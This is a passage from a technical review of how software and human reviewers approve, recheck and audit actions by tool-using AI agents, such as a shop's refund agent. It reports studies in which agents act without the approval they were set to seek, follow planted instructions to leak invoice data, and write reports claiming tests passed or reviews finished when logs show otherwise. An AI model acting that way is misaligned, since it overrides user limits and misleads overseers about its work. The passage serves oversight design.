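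The software around the agent should therefore choose the key, and the key should stay the same through a long pause. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. That works for quick retries, but a retry the next morning would get a different key, and two genuine $20 refunds to one customer within the same period could share a key. Phillip combines identifiers for the run and the step, which stay the same however long the clerk takes. The approval request's identifier would work equally well and would limit each approval to one payment.

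### When nobody answers

Frameworks differ in what they do when a reviewer doesn't answer. LangGraph waits indefinitely. Temporal's example agent cancels the action after five minutes by default. Code Mode keeps paused runs until the programmer's maintenance code clears them, and then marks them as rejected.

Software should normally treat a missing answer from the reviewer as a refusal. AWS usually advises this, and OpenAI advises it for agents that do cybersecurity work. However, a programmer may have to write the code that does this. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a timeout produces an empty answer, and the program checks for it before continuing. A simpler example on the same page processes an expense claim without that check. It would be safer for the payment tool itself to reject any call that lacks a valid approval.

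Refusing by default can still treat the customer badly. Someone with a broken coffee machine might wait a week and get nothing because the clerk was ill. Reminders and a backup reviewer make an answer more likely, but the information behind the request gets older while it waits.

A refusal also leaves the agent's earlier actions in place. When a reviewer rejects an action in Code Mode, the run ends, whereas OpenAI's SDK lets it continue. Code Mode has a separate rollback command that can undo earlier calls in reverse order, but only those for which a programmer has written an undo operation. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone this way.

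Work that continues during the wait can affect the pending request. With OpenAI's SDK, a reviewer can approve some calls and leave others pending, and the approved ones proceed. The shop's agent could settle ten other refunds while the coffee machine refund is pending. If those refunds used up the day's budget, the clerk would be approving a payment that the shop's rules no longer allow.

### When the facts change during the wait

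A *stale approval* is one based on circumstances that changed before the action took place. It no longer justifies the action, even if the reviewer judged the request correctly and nobody withdrew the approval.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that may spend ten credits a day and has spent nine. One agent asks a person to approve a one-credit transfer. While the request waits, another agent spends the last credit. If the software carries out the first transfer as soon as the person approves it, the team will have spent eleven. The two transfers come from different accounts, so checking only the accounts would not reveal the conflict.

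The same error occurs even when no person is involved and the gap lasts only a moment. In a test with 256 transfers and limited budgets, every method that handled the budget check and the payment together allowed exactly 50 transfers. A common arrangement, in which a policy engine called Cedar approved each request before a database carried it out, allowed about 81.

Peng and Wu describe two remedies. The software can reserve the credit when it sends the request, so that nobody else can spend it during the wait. Or it can check the budget again after the person answers and refuse the transfer if the money has gone. A reservation protects the approval but ties up money for a transfer that the reviewer may reject. A second check leaves the money available, but the software may have to refuse a transfer that the reviewer approved. A reservation seems reasonable for refunds that wait a few hours,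 but the second check is probably better for requests that might wait weeks.

Before software carries out an approved change, it should check that the data hasn't changed in the meantime, as well as that the approval is still valid. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows why in a test with live models and a protected file. One session read the file and queued a change for approval. A second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. The software then rechecked the first change's requester, file location, type of operation and permission, but not whether the file had changed. It released the change, which overwrote the newer version. This was a single run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

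Checking the approval and the record separately can also fail. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a support ticket that has reached version 8. Someone has revoked the approval for version 8, but an approval for an older version is still active. If the software checks only that an active approval exists and that the agent is working from the current version, both checks pass even though no active approval covers version 8. The software has to check that a single active approval covers the current version.

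LangChain advises programmers to check prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause. This is sensible, but it leaves open which changes should cancel an earlier approval. If a shop cancelled approvals after any change to a customer's file, its clerk would have to review the same request repeatedly.

### Which changes should block an approved action?

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, built a test called ShiftGuard to compare ways of answering this. It covers 16 operations that agents might perform on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or giving someone access. Another program changes something between the agent's proposal and the action, which makes the action unsafe in some trials but not in others.

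One operation publishes a copy of a dataset that has passed validation. Publishing is no longer safe if the validation result changes to "failed", but it is still safe if someone adds an audit entry to the same record. Either change raises the record's version number from 17 to 18. A note written elsewhere in the system affects neither the version number nor the safety of publishing.

Zheng and colleagues compared three checks. One blocks the action if anything in the system has changed, and another blocks it if the record's version number has changed. The third checks that the conditions that made the action safe, such as "validation passed" and "not yet published", still hold. All three run in the same database operation as the change itself.

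| Check | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe writes | Undeclared hazards that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 45.5% | Not reported |
| Any change in the system | 100% | None | 2 of 5 |
| The record's version | 80% | None | 2 of 5 |
| The safety conditions | None | None | 5 of 5 |

The figures for harmless changes come from 1,600 trials per check, and those for unsafe writes from 3,520. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of changes and forced each one into the gap before the write, so the 45.5% is not an estimate of how often unguarded agents cause harm in practice.

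The last column shows the weakness of checking conditions. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the programmers' conditions did not mention, and the condition check let all five through. In one, the approval for granting someone access had expired, but the conditions required only that an approval exist, not that it still be current. The two broader checks stopped three of the hazards because the record had changed. They missed the other two, a new reference to a file due for deletion and an exhausted quota, because those changes were in other tables.

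The choice between checking specific conditions and checking for a changed version depends on how well the programmers understand the action. For a refund, they can probably list the conditions: nobody has refunded the order yet, the amount is within the limit, the receiving account hasn't changed, and the approval hasn't expired. For an unfamiliar operation, a version check is a better start. It will interrupt people more often, but it can catch changes that nobody thought to list.

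The timing of the check matters too, because the record can change between the check and the write. Some programs read and check the record, then write in a separate operation. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between the two steps, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, no better than with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% were unsafe, so such a program could pass ordinary testing and still fail occasionally in real use. When the software instead checked the permission in a separate system before writing, 9.1% of writes were unsafe because someone could revoke the permission after the check.

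Adding a missing condition doesn't always fix the problem. Zheng and colleagues tried to protect files that other jobs still referred to by checking for references during the deletion. This worked if the new reference was already in place, but if another program was still adding it, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. Making both programs lock the file's record first fixed this, because one then had to wait for the other.

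The model should have no part in the check. In one variant, the software compared the record's current version number with the one the model had written into its proposal. Small models sometimes wrote the wrong number, which occasionally happened to match the new version. Across three models, this let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when the software used the number it had recorded itself.

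After blocking an action, the software should tell the agent why. Small open models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. They did so in only 1.6% of cases when the message included the failed condition and its current value. More capable models may do better with a vague message, but a clear one takes almost no extra work and would also help a clerk who has to decide again.

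### How long an approval stays valid

A simpler approach is to let every approval expire after a fixed time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, tested how quickly correct approvals go out of date in five simulators of self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network, an online marketplace and a service that distributes jobs among servers. A program approved proposed adjustments that were acceptable at first and checked them again later. In the sensor network, an adjustment was acceptable as long as the network lost no more than 10% of its data.

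After eight steps of the simulation, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions had become unacceptable, depending on the simulator. Elapsed time alone was a poor predictor of whether a verdict still held. In two simulators, the verdict on nearly half of all proposals had changed after a single step, and the share barely grew after that. In the marketplace simulator, that share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

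Shraga and colleagues therefore estimated a separate lifetime for each approval:

*lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step*

If a network is losing 6% of its data and the loss has lately changed by about one percentage point per step, the loss could reach the 10% limit in four steps. The approval is therefore valid for four steps, after which the system switches to a safe alternative. With this rule, the share of approvals that went out of date before use fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

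Shraga and colleagues compared the effect on performance in only one simulator, the sensor network. The average score there was −960 both without any expiry rule and with the estimated lifetimes. A fixed deadline lowered it to −1,200 because it also discarded approvals that were still good. The estimate can fail if conditions change suddenly, and the experiment involved no human reviewers. Steps also have no common length in minutes, so the percentages don't transfer to a shop or an office.

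Shraga and colleagues' method of measuring an approval's age does transfer. They count from when the system observes the facts, not from when the approver answers. If the agent reads the order on Friday and the clerk approves the refund on Monday morning, the approval is already three days old. Shraga and colleagues propose that each approval should record the facts and action the approver checked, the time of the observation, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and what to do if the approval is no longer valid.

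*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission with an expiry time can still outlast the task it was for. It also warns that asking people to reauthorise too often adds to approval fatigue. Software should therefore recheck permissions and return to the reviewer only when something relevant has changed.

The evidence supports tying each approval to the exact arguments and rechecking the safety conditions when the action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a suitable record. It names who may act, the action, its target, the important arguments and the period of validity, and includes an idempotency key where needed. If the clerk changes the payment from $180 to $90, the record must contain the new amount, and the old approval must not work for either payment.

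The bank can't check the shop's conditions for the coffee machine refund, but the shop can do so in its own database. In a single operation, it confirms that the conditions still hold and marks the order "refund in progress". Every other program that issues refunds or changes the order has to respect that mark. The shop then sends the payment with its key and records the result. If the order has already been refunded, the shop doesn't send the payment and tells the clerk why. If the customer has only corrected a typo in the complaint, the payment goes ahead without another review.

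## What does a reviewer need to know about the action awaiting approval?

Software can ensure that only the approved action runs, but that is little use if the reviewer misunderstood the action. The approval request has to show what the action will do and give the reviewer a fair chance of noticing a problem, but most current requests show much less.

### What current products show

Wang and colleagues compared the information that reviewers see in the products they surveyed:

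| What the reviewer sees | Example |
|---|---|
| Little more than a question such as "Allow this action?" | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| The command exactly as the agent wrote it | Claude Code |
| The command and why it might be risky | Gemini CLI, when the agent wants wider access |
| A comparison of a file before and after the change | Claude Code, for file edits |
| A plan of the work | Devin |
| A summary that expands to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

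Products most often request approval for single commands, and for those they usually show one line of code. That line is often enough for a programmer to judge the command, but not for most other people. Requests for less common decisions are more informative. A user may see a full comparison of the old and new versions before accepting a file edit, or a plan before a long task.

The coding tool Cursor offers the usual choices of yes, no and "always", and an administrator can also set it to warn the user or require a further check.

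Some actions never reach the reviewer, even when the settings suggest they will. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and later explained that it had inferred permission from the user's instructions. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval every time, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without approval.

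Even a complete command may not reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files, and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. In one example, a user told Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex requested approval for a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script would change one word in one file, but the request didn't include that explanation. Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent can access.

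Short commands can be even less informative. Approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code that file contains.

A system can run a command but hold back its effects until a reviewer approves them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of new, changed, deleted and renamed files instead of guessing what a command will do. YoloFS asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because that can't be undone. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, YoloFS held every change for review. This approach works well for files on one computer, but a system can't send an email to a customer and then hold back its effects.

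### What practitioners look for

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they skim them. When reading a request, 32% said they check which file it names, and 25% said they look at the command or title. Because respondents were describing their own habits, they may have overstated how carefully they read.

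The practitioners had trouble seeing what agents did between requests. In the survey, 63% doubted whether agents did what they claimed, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, and 46% wanted to see which resources it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing everywhere the agent had been.

Interviewees also judged requests by what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it. One questioned an agent's request to delete files, preferred to do necessary deletions personally, and relied on backups in case of a mistake. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request state whether and how the user can roll back the action, with a stronger warning if recovery is difficult or impossible.

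*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used OpenClaw, supports this. Students seemed to want confirmation most for an action that was hard to reverse and visible to other people. They were less concerned about the task the researchers had presented as having the highest stakes. However, the tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

Two-thirds of the practitioners were also less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. One interviewee had given an agent permission to edit a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and the agent changed others as well.

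Reviewers can approve actions that go beyond the assigned task even when the request describes them clearly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. One group of 34 had to decide whether to approve each of the agent's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The requests were in plain language and included the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants approved the seven extra actions 40% of the time.

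Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. Excluding those calls, the approval rate was still 32%, and about a third of participants let the agent read private messages it didn't need. The requests described the actions well, but a reviewer had to compare each one with the assigned task to notice that the agent had gone too far.

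### An action that looks harmless alone

Comparing an action with the task is harder when the evidence comes from earlier in the run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a note from a vendor that contains planted instructions. It follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then requests approval to send that file to the auditor.

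The last request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in report.csv several steps earlier. A reviewer who checks just the tool, the recipient and the file name will find no reason to refuse it, because the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is an ordinary name for a report.

A list of approved recipients therefore wouldn't prevent the leak. The reviewer might catch it by opening the attachment, but only if they remember the user's limit and have time to look. To judge the request without opening the file, the reviewer needs to see three facts together: the user allowed only totals, the file contains individual rows, and this email would send the file outside the company.

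### Testing four versions of the request

Hossain and colleagues tested how best to present such facts with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about requests that broke the user's rules. This produced 960 decisions, with 120 of each kind for each interface. The cases involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

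| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

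Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first interface and the third, and most of the improvement came with the additional facts. However, the first two interfaces didn't display the user's limit, so volunteers had little basis for noticing that a request broke it. A clerk reviewing someone else's case might benefit as much as the volunteers did, but a user who set the task might benefit less because they would already know the limit. The third interface added the limit and the log together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

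The fourth interface presented the same facts as the third but arranged them around a statement of what the action would do, and unsafe approvals fell by another 8.3 points. After adjustment for differences between participants and cases, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Organising the facts this way may help considerably, but the result is also consistent with no effect.

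The evidence on comprehension is equally uncertain, since the adjusted gain was 5.1 points and its interval also includes zero. The evidence for a time saving is somewhat stronger. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster than with the log, and the interval of 0.1 to 11 seconds just excludes zero.

More information also had drawbacks. Volunteers took twice as long with the fourth interface as with the short description, and approved 103 legitimate requests instead of 110. They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than most reviewers would see at work, and reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may be less alert than these volunteers.

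### Four design principles

Hossain and colleagues based the fourth interface on four principles:

1. Restate the user's limit. The screen begins with the original instruction in the user's own words, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from the software's record of the call, because the agent's description could be wrong. If any of these details change after the review, the software checks again.
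3. State the combined consequence. Directly above the buttons, the reviewer reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and a sentence explaining that the email would send it to the auditor.
4. Link each claim to evidence. The screen highlights the two earlier steps behind the statement, and the reviewer can open them.

The consequence statement contains no verdict. It describes what the email would send, and the reviewer decides whether that breaks the rule.

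To produce such a statement, the software has to track where the attachment came from. It records each tool call and attaches every source file's history to any file the agent makes from it. When the agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, the new file keeps a link to those rows. That link should remain if the agent later renames the file or copies it to another folder.

This method is deliberately cautious, which makes its wording ambiguous. The agent has to add up the raw rows to produce a proper file of totals, so "Built from raw invoice rows" could describe a safe file as well as an unsafe one. The reviewer would learn more from a statement of what the file contains, such as "This file includes 214 individual invoices."

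### A specimen request

The table below applies the four principles to the invoice case and adds four fields. The details are invented.

| Field | What the reviewer reads | Did the experiment test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Your limit | "Send the auditor summary totals only." | Yes, together with the log |
| Exact action | Email report.csv to the external auditor. No other recipients. | Yes |
| Consequence | The auditor would receive 214 individual invoices, with supplier names and amounts. | Yes, with different wording |
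| Evidence | Step 3: the agent selected the raw rows. Step 4: it wrote them to report.csv. [Open steps] [Open file] | Yes for the steps, together with the consequence |
| Reversibility | You can't take the data back after sending it. You can only ask the auditor to delete it. | No |
| Missing evidence | The software couldn't read the notes column, which may contain bank details. | No |
| Alternatives | Send totals.csv, which has 12 monthly totals and no individual invoices. | No |
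| If you refuse | Nothing goes to the auditor, and your reconciliation stays saved. The agent may propose another file, but it may not send the raw rows by any route. | No |

The reversibility field should describe what happens to the data, because an undo command may not restore everything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data someone has already copied. In the files study, 40% of the reports that recorded whether recovery was possible involved permanent loss, and another 29% involved damage that took substantial work to repair. Public reports probably overrepresent disasters, but they show why a reviewer would want to know beforehand whether the data can be recovered.

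Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action that could supply this field: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further step can put things right at a known and limited cost. To count as restorable, it has to meet three conditions:

- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
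- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

The auditor's email fails the third condition, even if the user has a perfect copy of the original data and can delete the message. For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible.

Restoring a file can also do harm. In tests where an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work every time. An approval request that includes "You can undo this" should therefore explain what else the undo would change.

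Classes like these are hard to assign in advance. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools, mostly by accepting an AI's suggestions, and the ratings matched their draft list for only 75. Assigning classes is hard partly because the same action can have different results in different settings. When they reopened a closed browser tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A request should use the information the software has about the particular action, and make clear when it's uncertain whether recovery will work.

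The missing-evidence field records uncertainty separately. Hossain and colleagues separated "unknown" from both "allowed" and "violation" so that a gap in the records wouldn't look like proof of safety. In the shop's refund request, the agent could likewise state that it has seen no photograph of the broken coffee machine, and the clerk could then ask for one before deciding.

The request lists an alternative because the auditor still needs the totals, and a reviewer who can choose totals.csv has less reason to approve the wrong file. The software should check the alternative as carefully as the original. Otherwise, an agent that has followed planted instructions could recommend a second bad file.

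The last field addresses a question practitioners raised about what a refusal covers. After one interviewee in the permission study refused several of Codex's requests, Codex stopped asking but continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, forbidding an agent to open a password file is different from forbidding anything that requires the password. In the invoice case, the reviewer probably wants to stop the agent from sending the raw rows by any means, including through a shared folder or in a file with another name.

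There are good reasons for the four added fields, but they make the request longer. Volunteers rated the mental effort of the fourth interface at 43 on a standard workload scale, compared with 27 for the short description. More fields could make the review even harder and distract from the consequence. AWS recommends storing the full context where the reviewer answers and highlighting the main factors in the decision. For the invoice email, the reviewer should immediately see the limit, the consequence and that nobody can take the data back. The other details could stay hidden until the reviewer opens them, except for any gap in the evidence that could change the decision.

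### When the consequence statement is wrong

Reviewers may stop checking if the software states the consequence for them. If it wrongly reports that report.csv contains only totals, a reviewer might trust it and approve the email more readily than if they had seen a plain log. Hossain and colleagues raise this objection and call the summary a new point of trust. Their links to evidence make checking easier, but reviewers may not open them. The volunteers saw statements that the researchers assumed to be correct, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would catch a false one.

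In a separate test of 120 unsafe actions, the software identified 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It was less reliable when the violation depended on earlier steps, as in the invoice case. It found 69 of 80 such violations with complete records, but only 51 with partial records. A company whose tools don't report everything they do should expect some false reassurance.

If the software can correctly state that an email breaks the user's rule, it can block the email, and a person may not need to review it at all. Hossain and colleagues tested blocking with two small open models. In 240 runs containing an attack, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 110 runs without blocking and in 13 with it. In 240 runs without an attack, the number of completed tasks fell only from 214 to 206.

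When the records were incomplete, the software also blocked every action it couldn't assess, and completion of legitimate tasks fell to 77%. The researchers suggest sending those uncertain cases to a person, with the missing evidence stated. This is a better use of a reviewer's time than confirming violations the software has already identified, but the request can't state the consequence neatly. It has to explain what the software couldn't determine and give the reviewer a way to find out.

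The consequence statement also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the statement. Run length doesn't seem to explain this, because across all 12-step cases they approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests with the log and 13 of 60 with the statement. These groups are small and overlap, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

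One possible reason is that a single sentence leaves out too many steps. Suppose the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a working sheet, uses the sheet to make an appendix, and merges the appendix into a PDF for the auditor. The statement "This PDF contains individual invoices" may be correct, but a reviewer who has never heard of the sheet or the appendix can't easily see how the rows got there. The request could show the route in one line, "invoices → working sheet → appendix → report.pdf", with each arrow linked to the step where the agent copied the data. Hossain and colleagues propose a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation, but their experiment tested neither.

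## How can a long run be made checkable?

One line is enough to describe the route from the invoices to the auditor's PDF, but not a run of sixty steps. Someone who returns to a finished run can read the full trace, which takes too long, or a summary, which may leave out the step that went wrong.

Most of a trace doesn't help a reviewer judge the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 runs by web agents. The average run had 12 steps, only three of which helped show how the agent reached its answer. The others were mostly scrolling, page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks. Labelling all 1,177 steps took about 20 hours.

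Summaries leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any readable report has to omit most of the log, but the reader can't tell from the report whether the missing actions mattered.

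### Errors hidden in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft Research on how to present a long run. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

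In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to answer a question about aquarium prices. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

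The aquarium question was how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save over four visits by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent's answer was an amount of money, which looks the same whether or not one of the prices used to calculate it is a guess.

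The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, although residents could get a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed that wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The question had no single right answer until someone made these choices, and in most runs the agent made them without the user noticing.

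Some participants had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided to trust it anyway. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### Three shorter displays

The second study tested three ways of condensing the trace. Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, reviewed finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, and the researchers counted that response as correct for some tasks. Every display linked to annotated screenshots, and the full trace stayed available.

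| Display | What it shows | Accuracy on wrong answers | Time on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 427 s | 92% |
| Citation | A short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 294 s | 83% |
| Specification | The task's requirements, ticked if the agent met them, and the assumptions behind the answer | 65% | 542 s | 100% |

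When the answer was wrong, participants were most accurate with the specification but also took longest. The three percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The times include thinking aloud and typing a reply.

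Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". They were judging the plan, but an agent can follow a good plan and still get one step wrong. For the aquarium, a sensible plan is to find the ticket prices, find the price of the passes, and compare the totals. A flowchart of that plan looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up.

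Evidence on the screen could be just as persuasive. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the screen showed the information they would have relied on themselves. Others opened only some of the screenshots but believed they had checked everything.

Hiding the process wouldn't solve the problem, because people also used it to find errors. One participant noticed that the agent had skipped a criterion, whether the author of a review had a child. People who used the specification sometimes felt lost without the order of events. They went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations.

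### Requirements, assumptions and missing information

Work the agent never did can appear as an unticked line in a list of the user's requirements, but it would be missing from a list of the agent's actions.

Participants especially liked seeing the agent's assumptions, because these showed where it could have gone another way. One complained that citations push the reader along the path the agent took, when other sources might give a different answer. A user who reads "assumes the family lives outside Washington" can correct it in seconds. The agent made that assumption on the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it assumed the family did live in Washington. It took the easier path both times, and a reviewer reading either run step by step would probably find nothing that looked like a mistake.

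Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One ranked the specification first for this reason and felt the other displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". In the aquarium task, a line reading "youth price not found, estimated instead" would have exposed the most common error.

These lists can't settle every question in advance, because people change their minds about what they want. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough.

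### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and interfaces.

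| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that the two extra correct judgements came from recognising good answers, and that the new display didn't help people catch more errors, since they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. The time saving is also uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

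The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers made the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. Participants also tended to check the parts with clear answers, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed the gap between the interfaces. People might not make that effort in everyday use.

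Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with a different design. In HANSEL, a model picks out the web pages behind an answer, and the software reopens them as live pages with the agent's searches and filters in place. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location on the page and see the right listings.

Fourteen people each checked four answers with HANSEL and four with an ordinary list of links. Both versions included the step-by-step trace. When people reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the correct one 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% without. The model found only 86% of the pages that human readers had marked as evidence,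 so a user who checks only the selected pages will sometimes miss a relevant one.

Both designs save time, but neither study shows that its design helps people catch more errors. In the four-interface experiment with the invoice email, most of the improvement came from adding information that the simpler requests left out. Participants in these two studies could already look up nearly all the information, and the new designs mainly made it easier to find.

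### The agent's account and the software's records

A green tick would be more reliable if it depended on something other than the agent's word. The agent writes its plan, running commentary and final report, but the software around it records each tool call as it happens, in a log the agent doesn't write.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found cases where an agent's report did not match its log. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only reading and text searches, and no command that runs tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but it had only inspected existing records.

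They also compared the order of actions in reports, plans and logs. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. Still, a report that agrees with the plan may give little independent confirmation that the agent followed it. This matters for the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews who treated the plan as an account of what the agent had done.

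False reports often cite real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the session records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. Another reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had sent its changes to the wrong place. This study and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's both draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, so they aren't independent.

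Software can settle some claims without a model's judgement. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and used the tool logs to check which files they opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, and the false claims were associated with more missed defects. Reviewers can use the log to prove that an agent never opened a file, but not that it understood the files it opened.

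A log entry marked "completed" has limits too. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, notes that such an entry doesn't show that the work reached its intended final state. For the refund, the records could establish the following:

| Record | Who produces it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls | The shop's software | The agent requested a $180 payment to a certain account | Whether the bank made the payment |
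| Reply to the call | The bank | The bank accepted the transfer | Whether the money arrived |
| Later check of the account | The shop's software, using the bank's data | The money arrived once | Whether the shop owed it |
| Final report | The agent | What the agent presents as done, and the choices it admits | Whether any of it happened |
| Stated reason | The agent | An argument the clerk can compare with the returns policy | Whether that argument led to the decision |

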